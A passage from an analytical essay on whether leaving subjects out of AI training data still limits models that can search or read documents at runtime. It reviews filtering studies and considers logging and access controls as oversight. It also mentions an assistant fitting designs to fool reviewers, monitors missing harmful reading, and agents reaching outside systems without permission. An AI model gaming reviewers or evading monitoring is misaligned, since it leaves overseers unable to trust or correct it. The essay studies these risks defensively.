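or 2.2 percentage points, and it is smaller if both models tend to miss the same questions. A gap of a point or two could be due to chance.

The difficulty of the questions is unclear. The researchers say they wanted questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract, but they asked Claude for a challenging, PhD-level question that requires deep understanding and solid background knowledge, with an answer contained in the paper. If most questions had needed background knowledge of the subject, the filter should have left a wide gap even with the abstract. The narrow gap suggests that a model could usually match one of the options to a sentence in the text, although the filtered models had also kept some general biology that may have helped them.

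After pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues added a safeguard that made models worse at using the supplied abstracts, but combined attempts to overcome it succeeded.

### Why reading an abstract is an easy test

In the open-book test, the model doesn't have to notice a gap, write a query or find the right document. O'Brien and colleagues compare it to retrieval with perfect results, where nothing in the context is noisy, misleading or contradictory. The reading is also easy, because each question depends on a single short abstract, and the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options. A procurement version would give the utility's assistant a paragraph that mentions the €200,000 threshold and ask which of four figures is correct, so the assistant would only have to repeat a fact.

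This test doesn't show whether a filtered model that passes it can plan a tender. The model might not think to look up the law, or it might miss that three contracts belong to one project.

These models can't settle the question. They were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the 100,000-token procurement manual is nearly 50 times too long for them. EleutherAI also warns that they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, because they had no training after pretraining. If a filtered model failed at a long search, we would learn little about the filter, because the unfiltered model would fail too.

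*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of searching, made up of factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Its hardest set includes only questions that strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, almost never answered correctly unless they could reason first. Another set tests reasoning over many documents in a long context. But general questions like these mostly don't concern a subject that a developer has removed from training. To measure the effect of removing a subject, researchers would need questions on that subject and two models that differ only in whether they learned it.

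For procurement, both models would have to be large enough to work as agents. After pretraining, they would learn to follow instructions and use search tools, with practice material that never mentions procurement. The researchers would give them three kinds of task:

- The user asks for a schedule to replace a pumping station and mentions only the pumps and a completion date. The score depends on whether the model looks up procurement rules at all.
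- The user asks how to award the contract, and the model has to search a collection that also contains outdated and conflicting documents.
- The user asks the model to prepare the whole tender, which takes many steps and several documents.

Removing documents could also make a model worse at searching in general, so the test needs matching tasks on a subject that both models learned, such as electrical safety rules. Write $S$ for a score, $u$ and $f$ for the unfiltered and filtered models, and $p$ and $c$ for the procurement and control tasks. The effect of leaving out the subject is then

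$$E=(S_{u,p}-S_{f,p})-(S_{u,c}-S_{f,c})$$

In an invented example, the unfiltered model scores 60 per cent on procurement and 62 on electrical safety, while the filtered model scores 35 and 57. Subtracting the 5-point gap on electrical safety from the 25-point gap on procurement gives an effect of 20 points. The researchers should repeat the test with larger search budgets, because an effect that disappears when the model reads ten times as much is friction, while one that remains looks more like a barrier.

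*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tests models without factual memory under more realistic conditions. Its method changes pretraining to give the models little practice in recalling facts about particular entities, such as people and places. They lost nearly all their ability to answer factual questions from memory. With evidence in the context, they did as well as ordinary models and often better. Their advantage was largest when the evidence was imperfect or incomplete, and they were more reliable at declining to answer when they should. The paper concludes that such models are well suited to systems with retrieval and tools.

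This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that missing knowledge will limit a model. An assistant that never learned the old €150,000 threshold can't confuse it with the new one. However, the method suppresses facts about entities across all subjects, whereas exclusion removes one subject together with its concepts. A "knowledgeless" model presumably still understands what a contract is, even if it can't remember which firm won one. Its success with imperfect evidence may therefore not carry over to a model that never learned how public bodies buy things.

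### Larger models and finer filters

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. One version of their filter discards whole documents. The other marks individual tokens, so the model can still learn from the rest of a page that contains a few medical sentences. When the two versions reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens did less harm to knowledge of biology.

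The 7,000-fold compute slowdown mentioned earlier came from removing tokens from the largest models' training data. Removing whole documents instead caused a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, the token-filtered models' answers were a quarter as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's, and a tenth as correct.

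The slowdown grew with model size. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even while the filtered models keep improving. Suppose the unfiltered model's error on medical text falls with training compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$, and the filtered model's as $bC^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. An unfiltered model reaches the filtered model's error with compute $C'=(a/b)^{1/\alpha}C^{\beta/\alpha}$, so the slowdown is

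$$\frac{C}{C'}=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, a hundred times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. The filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one, but its own error still goes down. That error matters more than the slowdown if the danger depends on what the model can do rather than on how it compares with others.

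In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test compared a model's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 when both rank the mutations in the same order.

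| Gain in correlation from the smallest to the largest model | Unfiltered | No viral proteins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got almost all of the usual benefit of scale on other proteins but only about 36 per cent of it on viral ones, with a wide margin of error (13 to 60 per cent). Filtering lowered the largest model's average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. It had no statistically significant effect on this test for the three smallest sizes, because models of those sizes learned little about viral proteins even without filtering.

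The averages also hide large differences between virus families. In the largest model, about three-quarters of the lost performance in predicting hidden parts of viral proteins came from a single family, the one the unfiltered models predicted best. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by fine-tuning, at a cost of about $80 or less.

The effect of filtering on viral proteins also varied with what the models had to predict, possibly because knowledge of other proteins carries over better to some properties than to others. The effect of a procurement filter would vary in the same way. An assistant trained on ordinary contract law could probably work out why a late bid is invalid, but it couldn't derive the figure of €200,000.

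The protein experiments don't test runtime knowledge. In all three tests, the models work on proteins without supporting documents, and a model that can process only amino acids couldn't read a research paper. The exam and health questions in the medical study also come without a reference text, so they measure what a model learned in training. Predicting a medical article is slightly different, because the model has the earlier paragraphs in its context when it predicts the later ones. But a model can be bad at predicting medical text and still be able to find an answer in a medical report.

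The two ways of filtering tokens could well lead to different open-book results. One lets the model see medical tokens during training but doesn't train it to predict them. Rathi and Radford note that the model might then still learn useful representations of these tokens. The other replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them in those passages. A model trained this way might struggle to read a medical textbook, because many of the words would be almost new to it. The biology filter was much less thorough, since it kept any document with only one term from its list. The models that succeeded with the abstracts may therefore not be a good guide to models trained with the strictest token filter, a question that an open-book test on medicine would settle.

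### Institutions are harder to remove than pathogens

Hazardous biology is a convenient subject to filter because its vocabulary is technical and much of the knowledge is in specialised papers. O'Brien and colleagues included a term in their filter list only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers came from papers on the proxy subject. A similar rule for public procurement would accept "restrictive technical specifications" but reject "contract", "budget", "permit" and "council", which also appear in sports reports, novels and product brochures. The filter would find procurement manuals but miss a novel in which a mayor gives a contract to his brother-in-law, because the novel would describe this in ordinary words.

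Even a filter with excellent recall leaves a lot behind when a subject is common. If a share $\pi$ of $N$ documents teaches something about it, and the filter catches a share $r$ of those, the number left is

$$N_{\text{left}}=N\,\pi\,(1-r)$$

The main training phase in the biology experiment started with about 410 million documents. If a subject appeared in 1 per cent of them, a filter with 98 per cent recall would miss 82,000. If it appeared in 30 per cent, the filter would miss about 2.5 million and remove nearly a third of the training data, including many of the engineering texts that the utility's assistant needs. The 1 and 30 per cent shares are invented.

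Filtering tokens would preserve more of the engineering, because it could cut a sentence about permits from a guide to pump installation and keep the rest. But a model can learn a surprising amount from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that researchers could get basic French out of GPT-2, an early language model, even though it trained on English documents that contained only occasional French phrases. Institutional knowledge is also harder to mark than French. No single word in "The contractor waited until the council had voted" is about procurement, but the sentence shows that a council vote can hold up a contract.

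A developer who wanted to remove institutions from the training data would also have to decide where the subject ends. A price list is information about markets, and a statement that a pump meets a national standard is information about regulation, but a pump engineer needs both. The biology researchers could start from more than 24,000 papers that experts had already labelled, part of a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. For institutions, the developer would need similar labels for news, fiction, emails and contracts. The labels wouldn't have to be perfect, because Rathi and Radford found that with enough training compute, even a poor classifier can be very effective if the developer sets it to catch nearly everything. But it then also removes more harmless text, which could be a large part of the corpus for a subject as widespread as institutions.

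O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but works badly for general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on particular facts. Knowledge of institutions includes both kinds. Thresholds, deadlines and forms are precise, and a filter could remove most of them. But a model can learn how officials respond to pressure, or why a committee puts off an unpopular decision, from almost any text about people.

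The closed-book loss would therefore probably be smaller and more uneven for institutions than for biology. A filtered assistant might not know the tender threshold, but the user could supply it in a single sentence. The assistant might still have a good idea of how to win over a council, which manuals seldom explain, because it would have learned much of that in training.

A stricter filter might leave the model without the concepts it needs to use a procurement manual. It might also make the model a worse engineer. MMLU and the other general tests would be poor measures of whether it can still design a pumping station that meets the town's needs and the safety code.

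## Does leaving knowledge out of training still make a system safer?

Suppose a developer manages to keep public institutions out of the training data for the utility's assistant. The argument that this makes the assistant safer has four premises:

1. The assistant starts each job without the knowledge.
2. Acquiring the knowledge at runtime involves friction.
3. The friction prevents harmful use, or makes it slow or visible enough for someone to stop it.
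4. The friction lasts as models improve.

Leaving knowledge out of training still makes a system safer for a while if the friction is real but temporary. If one of the other premises fails, other safeguards are needed.

### Is the knowledge really missing?

A model may be able to rebuild a missing subject from the ones it kept. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for unlearning, which means removing knowledge a model has already learned. In its example, a model identifies animals by their features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger, but not "big" or "striped", because the model also uses them to identify zebras. A user can then restore the concept by describing a big, striped cat.

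Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the model without the knowledge, and $\hat X$ the questions that call for it. They argue that with the right prompt

$$\hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X)\approx M(\hat X)$$

The paper's argument includes models that never saw the material, so it also applies to leaving material out of training. But the paper reports no experiments, and it remains open how closely a model that gets the material at runtime can match one trained on it when the subject is difficult.

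The tiger is an easy case because a few words supply everything that is missing. The rule on related contracts is nearly as easy, since the assistant can already add three prices and only needs to be told to do so. But it can't work out the €200,000 threshold from anything it knows, and no single sentence contains what a procurement officer has learned from several hundred tenders. Leaving a subject out of training is most likely to leave a real gap when the subject consists of many details that can't be inferred from other subjects.

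The gap also depends on whether the developer can find the relevant documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the shortage of good labels at scale as a critical challenge for filtering. It discusses an alternative in which training steers knowledge of a subject into designated weights, which the developer can then delete. Those weights also tend to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled documents on that subject. One such method still worked when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples, a level at which filtering fails.

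Outsiders can rarely check what a developer has removed. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all report filtering their pretraining data, according to *Beyond Data Filtering*. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025, none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how and how much, or how it had measured success. Newer reports don't necessarily describe more ambitious filtering. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for specific harms until later. After safety training, the model refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in the company's own tests. Safety training protects differently from filtering, because a model that refuses a request may still know the answer.

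### Can a model tell what it lacks?

The main evidence that filtering adds little friction is the open-book result, in which filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one once they had the right abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, notes more generally that a model can acquire missing capabilities through online retrieval, which limits what any training-time measure can guarantee.

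But somebody had put the abstract in the context. An assistant working alone has to notice a gap in its knowledge before it can fill it, and there is some evidence on how hard this is. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their models to separate medical tokens from others. The classifiers worked almost as well on models trained without medicine as on the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. So a model can apparently represent a subject as distinct without having learned much about it.

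Filtering training data can make a model easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. They suspect that the token-filtered model had learned to distinguish material resembling its training data from material it had never seen. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

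A developer could presumably use the same signal to train a model to search whenever a subject is unfamiliar, which would remove some but not all of the friction. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so an assistant might detect that a document is unfamiliar but be unable to identify what to search for. And a request for a pump replacement schedule contains nothing unfamiliar, so it wouldn't trigger a search.

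### When a person wants to do harm

A person who wants to misuse the assistant can notice what it doesn't know and search for the missing information on its behalf. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they point out that the person could also use the search tool directly. If harmful information is that easy to find, the model probably adds little.

This is a fair reply for information that a person can use as soon as they find it. It is weaker when the hard part is making sense of the information. What matters is how much the model adds to what the person could do with the documents alone:

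$$U=V(\text{person}+\text{documents}+\text{model})-V(\text{person}+\text{documents})$$

Here $V$ is the chance that the plan works. For a single threshold, $U$ is close to zero, because anyone can read a number. If the plan depends on understanding and combining forty documents, $U$ could be large. Leaving the subject out of training then helps only if the filtered model uses those documents less well than an unfiltered one would. A test with one abstract per question can't measure that difference.

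Friction also affects novices more than experts. A procurement officer who wants to steer a contract to a friend knows the rules and which file to attach. Someone new to the field may not know that the file exists, and an assistant without knowledge of the subject can't tell them. In biology, developers say they worry about novices in particular. O'Brien and colleagues quote a Google DeepMind statement about harmful help for novices and an Anthropic statement about people with basic scientific training. So friction that an expert would hardly notice could still be useful.

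Friction may also make misuse easier to detect. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model without the knowledge would have to reason at length in writing about the subject, which gives automatic classifiers much more text to check. An unfiltered assistant could take one line to suggest splitting a contract, while a filtered one would need the rules in its context and several paragraphs to find a loophole in them.

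Shumailov and colleagues doubt that such checks can be complete. Whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and a user can divide a harmful project into parts that each look innocent. A malicious user can even learn from a refusal which request was worth making. Shumailov and colleagues still conclude that providers need to filter what goes into and comes out of a model, because removing knowledge isn't enough by itself. O'Brien and colleagues also describe filtering training data as one layer of defence among several, as do Rathi and Radford. It is still unclear how much this filtering adds to the other layers.

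None of these checks apply when a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. That user can also fine-tune the model on the missing subject, though filtering makes this slower. The biology models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues say is not very much in absolute terms. They expect good training documents to be harder to get than computing time. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured relearning by how well a model predicts medical text, and by that measure fine-tuning undid filtering alone much sooner. The largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens, the length of the utility's procurement manual. When Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model against medical documents throughout pretraining, this took 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many. Some of the quick recovery may come from learning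 the style of medical papers, so it isn't directly comparable with the biology result, which tested knowledge.

### When the system itself goes wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant were concerned about a system that does something nobody asked for, and they didn't discuss knowledge acquired at runtime. The *February 2019 Newsletter* of MIRI, the research institute where Garrabrant worked, summarised their proposal as a call to prioritise "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". They suggested, for example, that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Leaving institutions out of a text corpus is a much weaker version of this, because the rest of the corpus is still by and about people.

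Friction works differently on a faulty system than on a person. A person may give up on a search because it is tedious, expensive or might get them caught. A faulty assistant might not weigh any of these, and could keep repeating a failed search. But it would have to find the right document itself. To plan around the council, it would have to look up how councillors vote while doing a job about sizing pumps, which would look odd in a log. The same search by a user would look normal, since people have many honest reasons to ask about councils.

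In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, approval means less if the system knows what its reviewers like. A short calculation shows how much less. Suppose a share $g$ of all designs are good, reviewers approve a good design with probability $a$, and they approve a bad one with probability $f$. Then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{g\,a}{g\,a+(1-g)\,f}$$

If half of the designs are good and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones, an approved design is good 90 per cent of the time. If the assistant learns how to make bad designs look convincing, and reviewers now approve 60 per cent of them, the figure falls to 60 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

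This doubt applies to every design from an assistant that learned about reviewers in training. If the assistant instead learned about them at runtime by reading their old comments, the utility can look up when it did so and check the designs it produced afterwards more carefully.

The same thing can happen more slowly without any reading. If the utility keeps adjusting the assistant until its designs pass review, it selects for whatever gets past the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker because it acts only between versions of a system, while a system with a model of its reviewers can fit every output to them. Oversight has a similar side effect, since the assistant learns something about what reviewers want each time one of them objects.

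*Thoughts on Human Models* concludes that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and avoid it completely if it is a bad one. An assistant trained without material on institutions but able to search the web does neither, because it would base its model of public officials on whatever pages it happened to find.

### A channel that someone can watch or close

Even when runtime knowledge is easy to access, it has to enter through a prompt, a search, a file or a saved note, and software can record each of these. Using knowledge stored in the weights leaves no such record. If an assistant trained on procurement rules proposes three contracts just under a threshold, nobody can tell from the proposal whether it took the threshold into account. If the assistant instead looked up the threshold ten minutes earlier, the log shows the lookup, which answers the question or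 at least gives a reviewer good reason to ask it.

More reading means more chances to notice a problem. Suppose a harmful plan requires 100 documents, and a monitor flags each of them with a probability of 2 per cent. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

A monitor that misses one document on a subject will probably miss similar ones, so the real figure would be lower. If the monitor also flags one ordinary document in a thousand, and the utility's assistants open 50,000 documents a day, somebody has to investigate 50 false alarms daily. Search agents can read millions of tokens for one question, so a complete log is of little use unless someone has decided what to look for.

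The operator can also cut off the assistant's access to outside information, for instance by blocking the web while it works on a design. Logs and closed connections protect only if the agent can't get around them, and in 2026 AI developers reported several cases in which agents under test reached outside systems without permission.

Access can also differ from one user to another. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could let its model search databases of dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, only when it is working for trusted users. Filtering then becomes an advantage, because the same model can serve everyone and only database access has to vary. In the utility, the procurement officer's account might open the procurement files while an outside contractor's account would not. If the utility has made a mistake about someone, it can withdraw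 access at once, but that person keeps whatever they have already copied.

Rathi and Radford propose two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Filtering has most of its effect early in training, so they expect that a developer could train the missing subject back in at a reasonable cost, while doing so would still be expensive for an adversary. The fully capable model would probably know the subject better than one that only reads about it. But its weights would contain the whole subject, so anyone who stole them would get all of it. A database can instead give a user only the documents that a job requires.

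Both proposals depend on the provider keeping the weights private. They also conflict with circuit breaking, the safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues added after pretraining. Circuit breaking changes a model so that its internal activity on text about the subject no longer resembles its normal activity on that text. This makes the model worse at using such documents for everyone, including trusted users, so a provider that wants to give those users access to the knowledge would have to run a second version without circuit breaking.

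### Will the friction last?

Prices have fallen and search agents have improved, so a delay that protects today may not protect in two years. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the longest tasks they can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. According to its figures, this length has doubled every three or four months since 2024. It passed 16 hours in 2026, and METR does not consider its tasks a reliable measure beyond that point.

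Suppose that leaving out a subject makes a job $k$ times as long, because the work now includes learning the subject. If task length doubles every $d$ months, a model without the subject can do the job

$$t=d\,\log_2 k$$

months after a model that has it. With $k=10$ and $d=4$, the delay is about 13 months. With $k=100$ it is about 27 months, so each tenfold increase in friction buys roughly another year. METR's tasks are mostly about software, which current models know very well, and the trend may be slower for a subject that a model has to learn as it goes. The formula also describes friction only. If the model lacks something that no amount of reading can replace, $k$ is effectively infinite and the delay doesn't end.

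One reason to expect the opposite is that filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew. But that result covers only the models' own knowledge, without documents, and larger models are also better at using documents. Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slipped through the filter or that it found with a search tool. They call for experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters, which is about the size of the biology models. Reflection AI's model is more than 70 times that size, so nobody has tested the most important range of sizes.

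If that happened, monitors could still read the long written reasoning that a filtered model would need. The protection would then come from being able to see the reasoning rather than from the difficulty of the task. It would last only as long as models reason in text that people can read and that reflects what the model is actually doing.

### Four versions of the assistant

The strength of the argument depends heavily on what the assistant can access. The table assumes that the filter removed most of the information about public institutions from the training data.

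| The assistant has | Starts without the knowledge? | Friction at runtime | Does the friction prevent or expose harm? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Yes | Very high for the system, low for a user with the manual | Yes for the system, hardly for that user | Mostly |
| A fixed document collection | Yes | High for anything outside the collection | Yes, for subjects the collection leaves out | Yes, if someone checks additions |
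| Open web search | Yes | Low for an informed user, higher for the system | Only with monitoring | Probably not |
| Open search and lasting notes | Only on the first job | Falls after the first job | Only if someone monitors the notes too | No |

The argument that leaving knowledge out of training makes a system safer is strongest when the assistant has no tools, because it then has only its weights and whatever the user types. If a fault leads it to form a plan that requires a permit, it can't look up who grants permits or on what grounds. An informed user can still paste in the manual, and larger context windows let them paste in more. Over time, the greater risk is that stronger models will infer more about institutions from the engineering texts they did train on, so less of the knowledge will be missing.

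With a fixed collection, the list of documents keeps out much of the knowledge that the training filter was meant to exclude, and the utility can change the list in minutes. It could include pump manuals and safety codes but leave out the procurement files, which even a better model then couldn't read. The weak point is mixed material, such as an old project folder that contains pump curves along with emails about which councillor to call first. The utility still needs both the training filter and the fixed collection, because restricting the documents would achieve little if the assistant had already learned about institutions in training.

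With open search, a user who knows what to ask for gets the rules in minutes for a few cents. The remaining friction is mostly in noticing what to look up, which affects a system acting alone more than this user, and search agents will presumably get better at it. The utility would have to rely on its search log and on someone reacting when an assistant that is sizing pumps starts reading about council elections.

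Lasting notes weaken the first premise as well as the others. Once the assistant has studied procurement for one job, it starts the next one with a summary. An hour of searching spread over a hundred jobs comes to 36 seconds per job. The notes may also hold unpublished information, for example that the council approves budgets faster just before its summer break. No training filter could have removed this information, because the assistant learned it from experience. However, a person at the utility can read 2,000 tokens of notes in a few minutes and delete the lines about the council, which nobody can do with the weights of a model that learned the subject in training.

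### What honest users lose

The missing knowledge makes the assistant harder for everyone to use. The utility has to know which documents to supply, including some that another assistant wouldn't need. If it forgets one, it may get a schedule that leaves no time for a tender, and a court may later void the contract. Leaving knowledge out can therefore cause harm too, though of a more ordinary kind than the harm it is meant to prevent.

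Documents can't replace everything a model would have learned. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about, and that a system with no model of people would struggle to fill them in. The utility might ask for the cheapest station that can handle peak flow, without mentioning that the site is next to a row of houses. An assistant that knows how people live would ask about noise at night, but one without that knowledge would need a document about it, which nobody would think to attach because the need for quiet at night is so obvious.

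Runtime access gives back some of the lost usefulness and some of the danger. Suppose that with no access at all, leaving out the subject would prevent an expected harm $H$ and cost honest users $L$. Access restores a share $m$ of the lost ability to people who would misuse it and a share $a$ to honest users. The omission is worthwhile if

$$(1-m)\,H>(1-a)\,L$$

When $m$ and $a$ are equal, they cancel out, so open search for everyone shrinks the benefit and the loss from leaving out the subject by the same proportion and doesn't change whether the omission was a good idea. If $H$ is 10 and $L$ is 15, the omission isn't worthwhile, and if search restores 80 per cent on both sides, the omission prevents a harm of 2 at a loss of 3. But if access controls restore 80 per cent to honest users and only 20 per cent to the others, the omission prevents a harm of 8 at the same loss of 3. These numbers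 are invented, but they show why access that depends on the user matters more to the argument than friction that slows everyone equally.

Whether leaving knowledge out is worthwhile depends heavily on the subject. Few honest users need to know how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and the possible harm is enormous, so omitting that knowledge can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a small share of attempts. Knowledge of how institutions work is harder to justify omitting, because almost every public project involves them and most misuse of this knowledge causes financial loss rather than deaths. The strongest reason to omit it would be the danger from a very capable system that pursues its own goals. That danger is hard to quantify, and such a system would also be the most likely to find the missing knowledge by itself.

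Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods developers use to make models safe, including filtering training data, can equally serve censorship. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies start by removing politically "problematic" material from training data. Censorship can also affect other companies' models. Even Western models show some self-censorship when users write in Simplified Chinese, because much of the text available in that form has already passed through state control.

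Ball and Hackemann note that a model can't produce information missing from its pretraining unless later training or its context supplies it. An open search tool therefore limits what a censor can achieve by filtering. An operator who both filters the training data and closes the runtime channel has far more control, and this combination is also the one that protects best in the case of the fixed collection. If the utility has left procurement out of that collection, the assistant can't help a resident who suspects that the pumping station contract went to the mayor's brother-in-law and asks how to challenge the award.
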